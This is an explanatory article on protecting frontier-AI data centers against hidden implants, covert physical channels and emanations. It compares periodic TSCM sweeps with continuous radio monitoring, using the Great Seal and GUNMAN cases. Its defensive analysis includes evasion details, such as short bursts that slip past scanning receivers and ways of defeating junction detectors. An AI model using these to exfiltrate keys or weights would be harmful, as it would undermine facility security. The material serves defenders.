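# Spectrum monitoring and technical surveillance sweeps in large computing facilities

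## What sweeps and monitoring look for, and why data halls are a hard place to look

Technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM) involve searching for and preventing hidden devices and technical weaknesses that let information leave a space. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM)* also includes exploiting such technology. The basic unit of the work is the sweep, in which a trained team examines a space for a limited time using instruments and physical search. According to FCDO Services' *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM)*, British government teams check the physical boundary of the space and whether its users follow the rules, such as a ban on mobile phones. They also search for suspicious items, hiding places and signs of disturbance.

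Technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM) developed in embassies, offices and meeting rooms. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Physical Security* still covers TSCM alongside the protection of US diplomatic posts and of rooms for classified intelligence. Methods that work well in a conference room may not work in a data hall, the large room of server racks at the core of a data center.

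### Why the question has reached AI

The most valuable things in a data center that trains frontier AI models are the models' weights, the parameters that a model acquires in training and that encode what it can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and argues that a thief who has the weights can use the model without restriction for the cost of running it. Research secrets and the cryptographic keys that unlock the weights are also targets. RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and leave with.

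RAND sorted defenses into five levels by the attacker each should withstand. A system at the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a nonprofit task force, describes that attacker in the same terms as RAND. The attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion and state infrastructure. The draft's main use case is a laboratory close to automating AI research, where a stolen model could speed up a rival's whole program.

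Nobody has yet built such a facility. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. Nevo later wrote in a policy proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority state operations. The task force wants the option to exist by 2028 or 2029.

Experts disagree about how much of this threat would come through hidden hardware or stray signals. Those RAND interviewed largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about side channels, which are leaks through physical by-products of computing such as sound or power draw. On the top security levels, some thought the measures of SL3, the level meant to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders, would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's best operation. RAND nonetheless put routine,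 meticulous sweeps for unauthorized devices at SL3, so a company has reason to do them even if it doubts that it faces an attacker with a billion-dollar budget.

### Three kinds of target

An implant is hardware that someone has secretly added to equipment or a building to collect or transmit information. Reuters reported, in *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation Thailand, 2025), that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments to catch smugglers. Two people in the supply chain described a 2024 case in which small trackers were hidden in the packaging of Dell servers and in the servers themselves. The trackers revealed location but no other data. Resellers evidently found some of them, since one source had seen pictures of their removal. It is unknown how many went unnoticed, but the case shows that a small transmitter can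 reach a customer inside a server.

Malware can also turn ordinary equipment into a transmitter by deliberately varying some physical effect of a computer, such as its sound, light, radio emission or power draw. This is called a covert physical channel. *Fansmitter*, for example, used cooling fans, and RAND lists others that used internal speakers, data cables and memory buses. Such channels matter most where there is an air gap, the practice of leaving a computer or network with no connection to outside networks. Even so, one of RAND's experts estimated that there are about 300 unintended communications a year between classified air-gapped networks and the outside. Most known attacks crossed the gap on USB drives, but an attacker who has got code in and has no drive to carry the data out can use a covert physical channel instead.

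Emanations are unintended signals that equipment gives off even without an implant or malware, and they can reveal what it is processing. Governments call the problem and its remedies TEMPEST. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) gives a modest example, using recordings of server noise, some from a working data center with several tenants, to estimate how much power the servers were drawing.

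Detection methods differ in which of these they can detect. An in-place monitoring system uses permanently installed radio receivers to monitor a building's spectrum around the clock. A wireless intrusion detection system is narrower and recognizes only devices that use known standards such as Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cellular. Telemetry is operating data from the machines themselves, such as fan speed, temperature and power.

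| Method | Implant that transmits | Equipment that malware makes signal | Emanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Yes, and physical search can find it even when silent | Only while it signals, and only with the right sensor; there is no foreign object to find | Only with specialist measurement |
| In-place monitoring system | Yes, when it transmits in a band the receivers cover | Radio channels only | Experimental |
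| Wireless intrusion detection system | Only if it uses a known standard | Rarely | No |
| Telemetry | Rarely, unless it disturbs the machine that hosts it | Yes in principle, where the channel changes a reading | No |

The last column is weak because monitoring compares what it measures with a baseline, the recorded normal state of a space or machine, and a healthy server that leaks as it works is part of that baseline. *Next-Generation Radio-Frequency Monitoring in Secure Environments* (Nguyen, Laird and Gross, 2023), an article in the journal of the US National Security Agency, describes the task as separating anomalies from normal activity, and significant anomalies from the rest. It adds that security staff often deploy detectors for emanations only when they already suspect a particular leak, because emanations can take so many forms. Facilities usually rely instead on preventing leaks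 with shielding, filters or distance.

Implants can also be hard to find because an attacker can spread a signal thinly over a wide band, hop between frequencies or transmit in short bursts. Nguyen and colleagues compare a scanning receiver to guards whose single screen switches from camera to camera, so they see only what happens in front of the camera being shown. An attacker can also disguise a signal as one that belongs in the building.

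### Signal, noise and how much can leak

Engineers express signal strength in decibels (dB), a logarithmic measure of ratio. An increase of 10 dB means ten times the power, 20 dB a hundred times, and 3 dB about double. Radio power in dBm is measured relative to one milliwatt, so 0 dBm is one milliwatt and −90 dBm is a billionth of a milliwatt. Sound is measured relative to an air pressure of 20 micropascals, according to Acentech, an acoustics consultancy, and the common unit dBA adds a correction for human hearing. Figures in dBm and dBA therefore cannot be compared.

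Bandwidth is the width, in hertz, of the range of frequencies that a signal occupies or a receiver takes in at once. The noise floor is the background level below which a receiver cannot pick out a signal without special processing, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal's power divided by the noise power. A wider bandwidth raises the noise floor because, at room temperature, heat alone produces about −174 dBm of noise in each hertz. A receiver that takes in one kilohertz at a time therefore has a floor no lower than −144 dBm, and one that takes in a megahertz has a floor no lower than −114 dBm. The wider receiver covers the spectrum quickly but misses faint, narrow signals that the narrower one can detect in a much slower sweep.

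Strong signals nearby raise the noise floor further. *Exploring Ambient Radio Frequency Emissions* (2024) reports measurements taken at several locations with a handheld spectrum analyzer, an instrument that displays power at each frequency. Where emissions were strong, the researchers had to weaken the input to the instrument, and each 10 dB of weakening raised its noise floor by 10 dB. A sweep team near a powerful source has the same problem, because weakening the input enough to handle the strong signal can hide a faint one below the noise floor.

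The Shannon-Hartley formula gives the most information that a noisy channel can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio expressed as a plain number rather than in decibels. If a channel is 1,000 hertz wide and its signal is a hundred times weaker than the noise, the SNR is 0.01, or −20 dB, and the capacity is 1,000 × log₂(1.01), about 14 bits per second. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 18 seconds, and sending a terabyte of model weights would take more than 17,000 years.

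The formula assumes steady random noise and perfect coding, so a real channel carries less data. Even so, a signal well below the noise floor can carry information if the intended receiver knows what pattern to look for and can add it up over time. The defender usually doesn't know the pattern but can place a receiver much closer to the source. Limited capacity also makes small secrets easier to leak than large ones. RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel, because the files are so large and the channels so slow, but it warns that leaking a key to those weights is quite feasible. A defender who worries only about bulk theft will therefore set the alarm threshold too high to detect the leak of a key.

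### A data hall beside a meeting room

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), divides an AI data center into functional zones, including those for computing, storage and outside access. The computing zone contains rows of tall metal racks filled with servers, which are packed with accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. One high-speed network connects the accelerators within a rack and another connects the racks, over copper and optical fiber. Power units feed the racks, and fans or circulating liquid remove the heat. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that controls and reports on fans, power and temperature independently of the main system. The draft lists this controller among the threats to an AI data center, although much of the telemetry also comes from it. The draft leaves the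 building, its power and its cooling to a companion effort, so it does not cover many of the places where a sweep team would look.

People also keep changing the hall. Even legitimate maintenance alters the baseline, and somebody has to explain each replaced power supply or re-routed cable. Vendors, electricians and cleaners come and go too. RAND stresses that a contractor with access to the room can pose a threat even if the job doesn't involve the sensitive system. It cites attackers who posed as night janitors at a London bank and fitted its computers with keyloggers, devices that record typing. Thiergart and colleagues propose that a fully vetted employee escort every vendor continuously.

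The most obvious difference between a data hall and a meeting room is size. *Impact of Noise Inside Server Room*, by Alnuaimy, Shushura and Zhyrov, studies a server room of 20 by 15 feet, about the size of a modest meeting room, that held two racks. Data halls vary too much for one typical figure, but a hypothetical hall with 1,000 racks, each needing 30 square feet including its share of the aisles, would cover 30,000 square feet, 100 times the area of that room. With ten servers per rack and eight accelerators per server, it would contain 10,000 servers and 80,000 accelerators, plus fans, switches and power supplies. A meeting room might have a screen, a conference phone and some laptops. Sweepers use a nonlinear junction detector, a handheld device that finds semiconductors by the harmonics they return when lit with radio energy. It is useful against a bare wall, where a semiconductor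 stands out, but struggles in a data hall because it also detects the legitimate equipment.

Data halls are also louder than offices, though measurements of the difference vary. Alnuaimy and colleagues recorded 73 to 83 dBA around their two racks and about 65 dBA in the nearby offices, and they cite 70 to 80 dBA for an average data center. Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, repeats an average of 92 dBA from a company that sells hearing protection, so that figure deserves some caution. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), a review, gives 40 to 83 dBA for server rooms and finds few systematic studies. *Noise Exposure and Hearing Loss among Brewery Workers in Lagos, Nigeria* reports a quieter office setting, where meters worn by staff averaged 47.7 dBA. A hall at 70 to 80 dBA has roughly 170 to 1,700 times the sound power of that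 setting.

Most of that noise comes from fans. According to *Fansmitter* (2016), fan noise grows with the fifth power of rotation speed, so doubling the speed adds about 15 dB. The noise therefore changes as a hall's workload rises and falls, which helps hide a signal made of fan noise. Fan noise offers less cover in liquid-cooled rooms, which Data Center Knowledge notes are typically quieter, and a server without fans cannot produce such a signal.

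For radio, the evidence is thinner and less direct. *Ion-trap measurements of electric-field noise near surfaces* (2014), a physics review, reports more electrical noise inside commercial buildings than outdoors between 30 kilohertz and 30 megahertz, but those buildings were not data centers. The more relevant *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) measured how radio waves travelled inside a server's enclosure and found steep changes when the power supply and then the main fans came on. This result from one server does not show that 10,000 of them would make every band unusable. A hall could even be easier to search in one respect. Thiergart and colleagues would ban wireless devices from protected areas altogether, and under such a ban a single Wi-Fi or cellular signal would stand out as it never would in an office. A covert signal is more likely to be hidden in the broad, shifting clutter that the machines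 themselves produce. Nguyen and colleagues describe the US intelligence community's research program on this problem, but its test sites reproduce a secure office, so its results will not settle the matter for data halls.

### Where the effort should go

There are four competing views on how to defend a data hall. Supporters of periodic sweeps argue that trained people with instruments, searching by hand where necessary, are still the best way to find a device that is switched off or dormant. Supporters of continuous radio monitoring reply that a sweep covers only a few days of the year, and that only permanent receivers have a fair chance of catching a brief transmission. A third group would monitor the machines' own telemetry, arguing that malware cannot signal through a fan or a power supply without changing how that part behaves. The fourth view, prominent in the draft SL5 standard, is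 that some signals will always escape detection, and that the money should go into shielding, isolation and hard limits on outgoing data so that an undetected leak carries too little to matter.

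## The case for periodic sweeps by trained teams

Government TSCM services justify sweeps on the grounds that a hidden device is a physical object. A receiver can detect a device only while it transmits, so it misses a recorder that someone collects by hand or a transmitter that its operator has switched off remotely. A trained person can look for both by opening the object that might hide them, comparing it with an identical one and asking who brought it in. The U.S. Department of Energy also enlists staff in its headquarters rules, *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures* (2024), because people who use a room every day may notice small changes that point to a concealed device.

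The U.S. Air Force offers commanders "reasonable assurance" that an area is free of active devices, but warns that nobody can guarantee it absolutely (*The Air Force Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM) Program*, 2019). It considers physical security, vetting and control over equipment the most effective obstacles to bugging. It also thinks an adversary may turn to technical surveillance only after hacking and human agents have failed.

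### How a sweep proceeds

Planning a sweep starts with secrecy, because the room may already contain a microphone. An adversary who hears about the sweep can switch the device off, or remove it and put it back later. The Air Force therefore wants sweep requests to come over secure lines from outside the building, and it treats a request made any other way as compromised. It gives the commander a 90-day window rather than an exact date. The Department of Energy forbids staff to discuss or email about a coming sweep in the area to be swept.

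The team has to look like part of the normal workforce, and the team leader stops the sweep if word of it gets out. Air Force rules call for unescorted access to the whole facility, a discreet way to bring in the instruments, and floor plans and network maps on request. The Department of Energy tells staff to stay at their desks, leave computers and printers on, and write any questions for the technician on paper. The Air Force will not sweep an office while its occupant is away, and usually will not sweep a new building until it is furnished and in daily use, because an adversary has little reason to leave a device running in an empty room.

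In the technical search, a team looks for anomalies in the electromagnetic and acoustic environment. FCDO Services uses both passive equipment, which only receives, and active equipment, which sends energy into an object and measures what comes back. For the radio survey, a technician steps through the spectrum with a spectrum analyzer and compares the result with a baseline, which might be a recording from an earlier visit or one made outside the building. Broadcast signals are usually stronger outdoors, so if a signal is stronger indoors, the technician looks for its source by moving the antenna and watching the signal level. Air Force teams may also examine the content of intercepted signals, which can establish whether an unknown signal carries sound from the room.

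The physical search covers furniture and equipment as well as walls. Searchers lift ceiling tiles, unscrew wall sockets and look for fresh paint, new screws or disturbed dust. Thermal imaging can help them choose where to look. A working device turns nearly all the power it draws into heat, so an infrared camera may show a warm patch on a wall or chair. This works even on a recorder that never transmits, as long as it is running and warmer than its surroundings.

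Devices can also send information out over existing wires, and the Air Force mentions computer networks, telephone lines and power lines. Technicians check the voltage on telephone lines, look for radio-frequency signals on the power wiring, and send short pulses down cables to time the echoes. A splice reflects part of the pulse, which travels through typical cable at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a tap 10 meters away returns an echo after about 100 nanoseconds. On a computer network, technicians compare every connected device with the inventory. Air Force commanders must give the team access to all information systems and make the administrators available.

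Technicians use X-rays last, on objects that they cannot open without damage or whose insides they cannot interpret. Most electronic equipment is full of parts that a technician cannot identify by sight, so the technician needs to compare the X-ray image with one of a clean example of the same model.

Anyone who finds a device leaves it alone, says nothing near it and reports it from outside the building. The Department of Energy applies the same rule of silence to the rooms above, below and beside the one where the device was found. Work continues as usual, but without classified conversation, so that whoever is listening doesn't learn of the find and investigators can study the device while it still operates. A laboratory may later take it apart. More often, the team finds only weaknesses, and the Air Force then requires a written report within 30 working days. The commander has 90 calendar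 days to reply, stating what the unit has fixed and why it accepts the remaining risks.

### Finding a device that has no power

The nonlinear junction detector is the most direct way to find a silent device. It transmits at one frequency, such as 800 megahertz, and has receivers tuned to two and three times that frequency, in this case 1,600 and 2,400 megahertz.

In plain metal, current is proportional to voltage, so the metal reflects only the frequency that reaches it. A semiconductor junction passes current more easily in one direction than in the other. For small voltages, the current I through such an object is roughly

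I = aV + bV² + cV³

where V is the voltage and a, b and c depend on the material. The detector's radio wave produces a voltage that swings back and forth as V = A cos(ωt), where A is the size of the swing and ω sets the frequency. Squaring the cosine gives a component at twice the frequency, of size bA²/2. Cubing it gives one at three times the frequency, of size cA³/4. The object radiates some of this energy, and the detector's receivers pick it up.

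The relative strength of the second and third harmonics helps identify the object. A semiconductor junction conducts better in one direction than the other, which makes b large and the second harmonic strong. Two pieces of metal with a film of rust between them also distort the current, but about equally in both directions. Reversing the voltage then reverses the current, which can happen only if b is close to zero, so the third harmonic dominates. A rusty nail in a wall can still cause a false alarm, so operators often tap the spot, since vibration disturbs a loose, corroded contact more than a soldered component.

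The detector's own transmission supplies the voltage this process needs, so a phone that is switched off or a recorder with a dead battery responds much as a working one does.

This method works only at short range. The power that reaches the object falls with the square of the distance. The second harmonic's power grows with the square of the power received, so it falls with the fourth power of distance, and it weakens with the square of the distance again on the return trip. The returned signal therefore falls with the sixth power of distance, and doubling the distance weakens it by a factor of 64, or about 18 dB. Operators therefore have to pass the antenna slowly over every surface at close range.

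The British engineer Charles Bovill invented the nonlinear junction detector during the Second World War to find corrosion under aircraft paint. Corrosion now causes false alarms when the device is used to search for bugs. A British company began selling it as a bug detector, under the name Broom, in 1972. Intelligence services learned to defeat it. From 1968, the CIA fitted its bugs with a component that absorbed the detector's energy, and metal shielding can also block the radio wave. Soviet builders mixed thousands of diodes into the concrete of a new US embassy in Moscow so that a detector would respond almost everywhere.

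### What searches have found

A nonlinear junction detector would also have been useless against the most famous bug of the Cold War, which contained no semiconductors. In the fall of 1951, a British officer in Moscow using a radio receiver heard two British diplomats talking in another room of their embassy. An American officer had the same experience at the US embassy. British and American teams investigated and found nothing, according to *The Great Seal Bug Part 4*, a web page that reproduces the State Department's official history of the case. ASIS International's *A Trojan Seal* (2010), by Ken Stanley, a former chief technology officer of the department's Diplomatic Security Service, says that searchers at an allied embassy stripped an office down to its framing. Several inspections of Spaso House, the American ambassador's residence, also failed.

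The bug at Spaso House was inside a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. Maneki (2012), in *Learning from the Enemy*, a National Security Agency (NSA) history, writes that Soviet schoolchildren presented it to the ambassador in August 1945. The device was a cavity resonator, a small metal chamber with a thin membrane and an antenna. It had no battery, wires or electronic components. Soviet operators beamed a radio signal at the house, voices in the study made the membrane vibrate, and the vibration changed the signal that the antenna sent back. With the beam off, the device was inert. State Department engineers checked the carving twice with a metal detector in 1951, but the resonator contained no iron, so the detector responded only to the screws and studs on the back.

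Joseph Bezjian, a State Department technician, suspected that the Soviets had known about the earlier searches and removed their devices in time. In September 1952 he had his equipment sent to Spaso House separately and moved in as a house guest, giving dinners and playing bridge. After three days, Ambassador George Kennan dictated a dispatch in his study that the government had already published. Bezjian, in the attic with a receiver, heard him almost at once. He carried the receiver down to the study, shortened its antenna to make the receiver less sensitive, and followed the signal to one corner. A colleague cleared the objects from a table there one by one, which did not affect the signal. Bezjian then took the carving off the wall and found that the signal came from it. He cracked it open with a mason's hammer, then spent much of the night demolishing the wall behind it and found nothing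 there.

The carving had a second, larger cavity, which the FBI concluded had once held an older, battery-powered device. Somebody had therefore replaced the bug while the carving belonged to the embassy. ASIS International reports that a Russian handyman once took the carving out of the study for about a week to repair a crack. Neither account links the repair to the replacement, but an object that leaves a secure room for a week needs to be inspected again when it returns. The Department of Energy now requires an inspection of any gift from a foreigner whom an employee met through work, even if the gift has no electronics.

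The Great Seal case is weaker evidence for searching by hand than its fame suggests. The metal detector and the demolition crews failed to find the device, and a radio receiver succeeded because the Soviets had no warning and kept their beam on. The first clues came by accident, from officers using receivers for another purpose, which supports permanent monitoring at least as much as it supports sweeps. Bezjian demonstrated the value of deception by giving the listeners something worth hearing and no reason to switch off.

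In 1960, the US ambassador to the United Nations announced that American searchers had found more than 100 devices in embassies and residences in the Soviet bloc. State Department engineers, whose number grew from one in 1948 to 15 in 1961, made more than 95 percent of the finds by US agencies in that period. These totals show that sweeps find real devices, but nobody knows how many they missed.

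Project GUNMAN later uncovered one set of missed bugs. In August 1983 the NSA learned that an allied government had found an advanced Soviet bug in its embassy's equipment. NSA analysts examined the bug and concluded that only the best-trained technicians were likely to find such a device by taking equipment apart and looking at it. In February 1984 President Reagan approved a secret plan to replace the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and bring the old equipment to NSA headquarters in Maryland.

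The embassy had no central inventory, and the diagrams often didn't match the machines that had arrived. NSA staff disassembled and X-rayed each replacement machine before shipping it, so they would have a reference for later checks. They sealed the crates with staples that had microscopic marks. The ambassador, who learned of the operation from a handwritten note, told his staff they were getting a communications upgrade. About 10 tons of equipment went in and 11 tons came out, mostly carried by hand because the Soviets had shut off the elevator. The NSA could buy only 50 of the 250 IBM Selectric typewriters it wanted, so it replaced the typewriters in the most sensitive offices.

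About 25 people then went through the old equipment, inspecting each item by eye, X-raying it and comparing the image with a known standard. On the evening of July 23, 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits inside a metal bar that ran along its length and looked solid from the outside. His colleagues spent the next morning arguing about whether it was a bug, since some models had memory circuits of their own. They decided that it was, based on the number of circuits and their position inside the bar.

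Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained implants. NSA-trained inspectors found seven more in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad, for a total of 16. Each implant sensed the movement of the parts that positioned the typing ball and sent the result by radio to a nearby listening post. A skilled technician could have installed one in half an hour, and the installation probably took place while Soviet customs held the typewriters.

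The first implant reached Moscow in 1976, so American sweep teams had missed the implants for about eight years. Maneki attributes this partly to the teams and partly to Soviet skill. Much of the teams' equipment dated from the 1950s and could not register very short bursts. The Soviets could turn the implants off remotely during a visit, and the implants transmitted in the same band as Soviet television stations. The Soviets also filtered out the harmonics that a nonlinear junction detector picks up.

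Physical search had failed too. In 1978, a technician X-rayed embassy typewriters, but he took images of only the motor, the switch and the starting capacitor because he assumed that any modification would be in the power supply. Most of the implants then in Moscow ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. That year, inspectors also found an antenna in the embassy's chimney, but American intelligence never worked out what it was for.

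GUNMAN is strong evidence for comparing whole machines with clean ones in a laboratory, and evidence against the earlier routine sweeps. The operation took presidential approval, months of work and more than 10,000 sheets of X-ray film. The technician who found the first implant still said he was lucky to find it, because he had looked at so many images that he could easily have missed it. The FBI later tried to find out which offices had used the bugged typewriters but could not, because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years.

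A much cruder device turned up in 2026. *Inside A Trojan Power Strip* (List, 2026) describes how OffSeq, a cybersecurity company, took apart a power strip that a client had grown suspicious of. Inside were a USB charger and the circuit board of a mass-market network camera, held together with insulating tape. The camera had captured no useful video, but it had recorded months of conversation. It used the manufacturer's ordinary cloud service, and its memory held a list of saved Wi-Fi networks, including a couple of phone hotspots, but none of this identified who had planted it.

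The device was discovered because somebody wondered about an everyday object, as the Department of Energy hopes its own staff will do. The case shows how long a cheap device can go undetected when nobody looks for it. A plain power strip contains few or no semiconductors, so a team with a nonlinear junction detector would probably have found this one in an ordinary sweep of the office.

### A device that is off on the day

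Because sweeps are brief, an adversary can switch a device off during the sweep or plant a new one afterward. Practitioners design much of their procedure to counter the first problem. An adversary who knows only that a sweep will fall within a 90-day window must either keep the device off throughout and collect nothing, or risk having it on when the team arrives. Staged conversations and normal office routine encourage the adversary to leave it on.

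Surprise does little against a device that rarely transmits. If an implant stores what it collects and transmits for a few minutes once a month, a three-day sweep at a random time has about a one in ten chance of even overlapping with a transmission. Practitioners reply that the radio survey is only one part of the work. Nonlinear junction detectors, X-ray machines and physical disassembly work just as well on a device that is off, and the less an implant transmits, the more the outcome depends on those methods.

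How long a device survives depends on how often teams sweep and how good they are. If sweeps take place every T years and each has an independent probability p of finding a device planted at a random moment, the device lasts on average T × (1/p − 1/2) years. With annual sweeps that succeed half the time, that is 18 months. With annual sweeps that always succeed, it is still six months, which is long enough to steal a cryptographic key. The assumption of independence is also optimistic. The teams in Moscow kept using the same old instruments, which the Soviets had designed the implants to evade, so each additional sweep added little to the chance of success. Investigators found the implants in 1984 by using a different method.

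The Air Force relies on guards, escorts and checks on incoming goods to keep anyone from planting a device after the team has gone. It regards a clean result as valid for as long as the area stays secure, and it normally refuses to sweep the same facility again. It makes exceptions for evidence of a penetration, unescorted access by outsiders, major building work and a few high-profile areas that foreign services target heavily.

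That reasoning suits an office where the furniture stays put for years. In a data hall, where technicians replace parts all the time, a clean result would start to go out of date almost immediately. The Department of Energy partly addresses this by distinguishing a survey, which examines a whole area, from an inspection, which examines a single change. It requires new equipment and furniture to be inspected as they enter areas on its recurring schedule. A data center could apply the same rule to every server and power supply at the loading dock, where an inspector can open a machine before it goes into a rack. Commanders of the Air Force's most sensitive projects may also buy in-place monitoring equipment to cover the time between sweeps, subject to approval by the manager of the sweep program.

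## The case for continuous radio monitoring

The main argument for permanent receivers is that, unlike a sweep team, they are in the building for every transmission. An adversary cannot evade them the way the Soviets evaded American sweep teams in Moscow, by switching devices off until the teams left.

CRFS's *RFeye Guard*, a manufacturer's product page, adds that listening devices now range from $20 bugs sold online to transmitters hidden in USB cables, light bulbs and authorized equipment. Some stay inactive until they connect to a mobile network. Even so, the company recommends using its receivers in addition to physical security and sweeps.

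### Known protocols or the whole spectrum

The term "radio monitoring" covers two quite different products. One is wireless intrusion detection. Nguyen and colleagues describe sensors that step through the Wi-Fi channels at 2.4 and 5 gigahertz (GHz), and sometimes the cellular bands, spending between 100 milliseconds and one second on each. Systems that comply with US Department of Defense policy run continuously and can also monitor Wi-Fi at 3.6 and 60 GHz. A central server compares the signals the sensors detect with the signatures and behavior of authorized devices, and some systems can block unauthorized connections.

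A monitoring system that decodes wireless protocols can often identify which device is transmitting. This helps with the most common breach, in which an employee walks in with a phone in a jacket pocket. Even that breach is expensive, because specialists then have to examine the phone. But an attacker can avoid detection by these systems by using a homemade signal format or a frequency outside the monitored bands. The systems are also slow. A sensor that spends 100 milliseconds on each of 30 channels returns to each channel only every three seconds.

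An in-place monitoring system measures radio energy across a much wider frequency range. CRFS advertises coverage up to 40 GHz. The system measures energy in any format, so it can detect a signal that follows no standard, but it must then identify the signal and determine whether it matters.

### From antenna to alarm

The chain begins with antennas. Each works well over a limited range of frequencies, so wide coverage requires several. A software-defined radio then digitizes the incoming signal, and a computer does most of the tuning and filtering. Nguyen and colleagues give two examples of these radios. The Ettus N320 has four channels that can each take in up to 200 megahertz (MHz) at once, at frequencies up to 6 GHz. The Signal Hound SM200C can either take in 160 MHz continuously or sweep up to 20 GHz at one terahertz per second.

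No affordable receiver can capture the whole spectrum at once. Recording 40 GHz continuously would take at least 40 billion samples a second, which at four bytes per sample is 160 gigabytes a second for each antenna. Most systems therefore scan the spectrum one slice at a time.

The computer next estimates how much power is present at each moment and frequency. *Searchlight*, by Bell, Watson and colleagues, describes a system that does this between 100 MHz and 6 GHz. The system first corrects errors introduced by the receiver. A very strong signal can overload the electronics and smear energy across the spectrum, so the software checks for overload and lowers the gain until the overload stops. Small mismatches inside the radio also create false copies of real signals at other frequencies, which the software removes.

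Searchlight then estimates the noise floor. Engineers commonly use the median power in the recording, but this fails when signals fill more than half the band. Searchlight instead starts from the lowest readings and adjusts them upward. It then slides rectangles of many shapes over a map of power by time and frequency, and marks any whose total energy is far enough above the floor. Rectangles that are short in time and wide in frequency suit bursts, while long, narrow ones suit faint steady tones. The software deletes each signal it finds before continuing, so that strong signals do not mask weak ones.

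Bell and colleagues give an approximate formula for the chance that such an energy detector succeeds:

P_d = Q(Q⁻¹(P_fa) − √N × SNR)

P_d is the probability of detection, P_fa is the probability of a false alarm, N is the number of samples in the rectangle, and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. A one-millisecond burst that is 1 MHz wide provides about 1,000 samples. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector has an even chance of finding it at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.074, or about −11 dB. An energy detector can therefore find signals well below the noise floor, but it needs four times as many samples each time the signal's power halves. The formula assumes that the rectangle fits the signal exactly.

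An anomaly detector compares these findings with the baseline. *Deep Predictive Coding Neural Network for RF Anomaly Detection in Wireless Networks* (2018) describes a detector that trains a neural network on normal activity and raises an alarm when the network's prediction errors rise. When given images of the spectrum, the network was accurate on strong signals but less accurate on weak ones.

A classifier then tries to identify the kind of signal. In *Blind Signal Characterization*, Rajagopal, Mathuria and Bharadia trained one to sort Searchlight's output into three broad families of transmission. It was right about 85 percent of the time on laboratory signals whose settings differed from those in its training data. An earlier version became unreliable when the researchers added a category for emanations from keyboards, mice and monitors, partly because many ordinary transmissions resembled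 them. More input features and a different training method helped, but the 85 percent figure excludes emanations.

Finally, the system has to show a guard where to look. CRFS compares the signal's strength at several receivers. In open space, doubling the distance weakens a signal by 6 dB, so a receiver that picks up the signal 6 dB more strongly than its neighbor is about half as far from the transmitter. But metal racks block or reflect the signal, which easily causes errors of 6 dB, enough to make the estimated distance wrong by a factor of two.

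The main alternative is to measure the difference in a signal's arrival time at separate receivers. Radio waves travel about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, so if a signal reaches one receiver 10 nanoseconds before another, the transmitter is 3 meters closer to the first. The positions that fit that difference form a curve across the floor. A third receiver gives a second curve, and the transmitter is where the two cross. This method requires closely synchronized clocks and a signal that changes quickly enough to time. A signal 100 MHz wide changes over about 10 nanoseconds, which is short enough to narrow the location to a group of racks. A signal 10 kHz wide changes over about 100 microseconds, in which time radio waves travel 30 kilometers, so timing is of little use inside a building unless the signal is very strong.

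### The chance of catching a burst

CRFS says its system scans at almost 400 GHz per second and is designed to provide "a 100% probability of intercept". At 400 GHz per second, a receiver covering 40 GHz returns to each frequency every 0.1 seconds. CRFS gives an instantaneous bandwidth of 100 MHz, so each scan takes 400 steps of 0.25 milliseconds.

Suppose that an implant sends one burst lasting a millisecond, at a random time and within a single step. The receiver picks up some of it if the burst and the receiver's visit overlap, and the chance of that is

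(1 ms + 0.25 ms) / 100 ms = 1.25 percent

The chance that the burst lasts throughout the receiver's visit, which gives the detector the most to work with, is only 0.75 percent.

Repetition greatly raises the chance of overlap. If the implant sends 100 bursts at independent random times, the chance that at least one overlaps a visit is 1 − (1 − 0.0125)¹⁰⁰, or 72 percent. The chance that at least one lasts for an entire visit is 53 percent. A 99 percent chance of any overlap requires 367 bursts.

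The claim of 100 percent is therefore true only of transmissions that are strong enough to detect and last about a tenth of a second or longer, which excludes a single short burst. It covers phone calls, video streams and even an implant that transmits for three minutes a month, since a receiver would return to the implant's frequency 1,800 times in those three minutes.

The advertised resolution of 1 hertz also needs careful reading, because CRFS's receiver cannot achieve it and the advertised speed in the same scan. Separating two frequencies 1 hertz apart takes about a second of listening. A receiver that spends only 0.25 milliseconds on each step cannot separate frequencies less than about 4 kilohertz apart, and one that spent a second on each step would need almost seven minutes to cover 40 GHz.

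How much this matters depends on how much data the attacker wants to send. At a million bits per second, a one-millisecond burst carries 1,000 bits, more than enough for a 256-bit encryption key. The attacker could send the key in one burst, and the scanning receiver would have a nearly 99 percent chance of missing it. A terabyte of model weights would take eight billion such bursts, and the receiver would almost certainly detect some of them.

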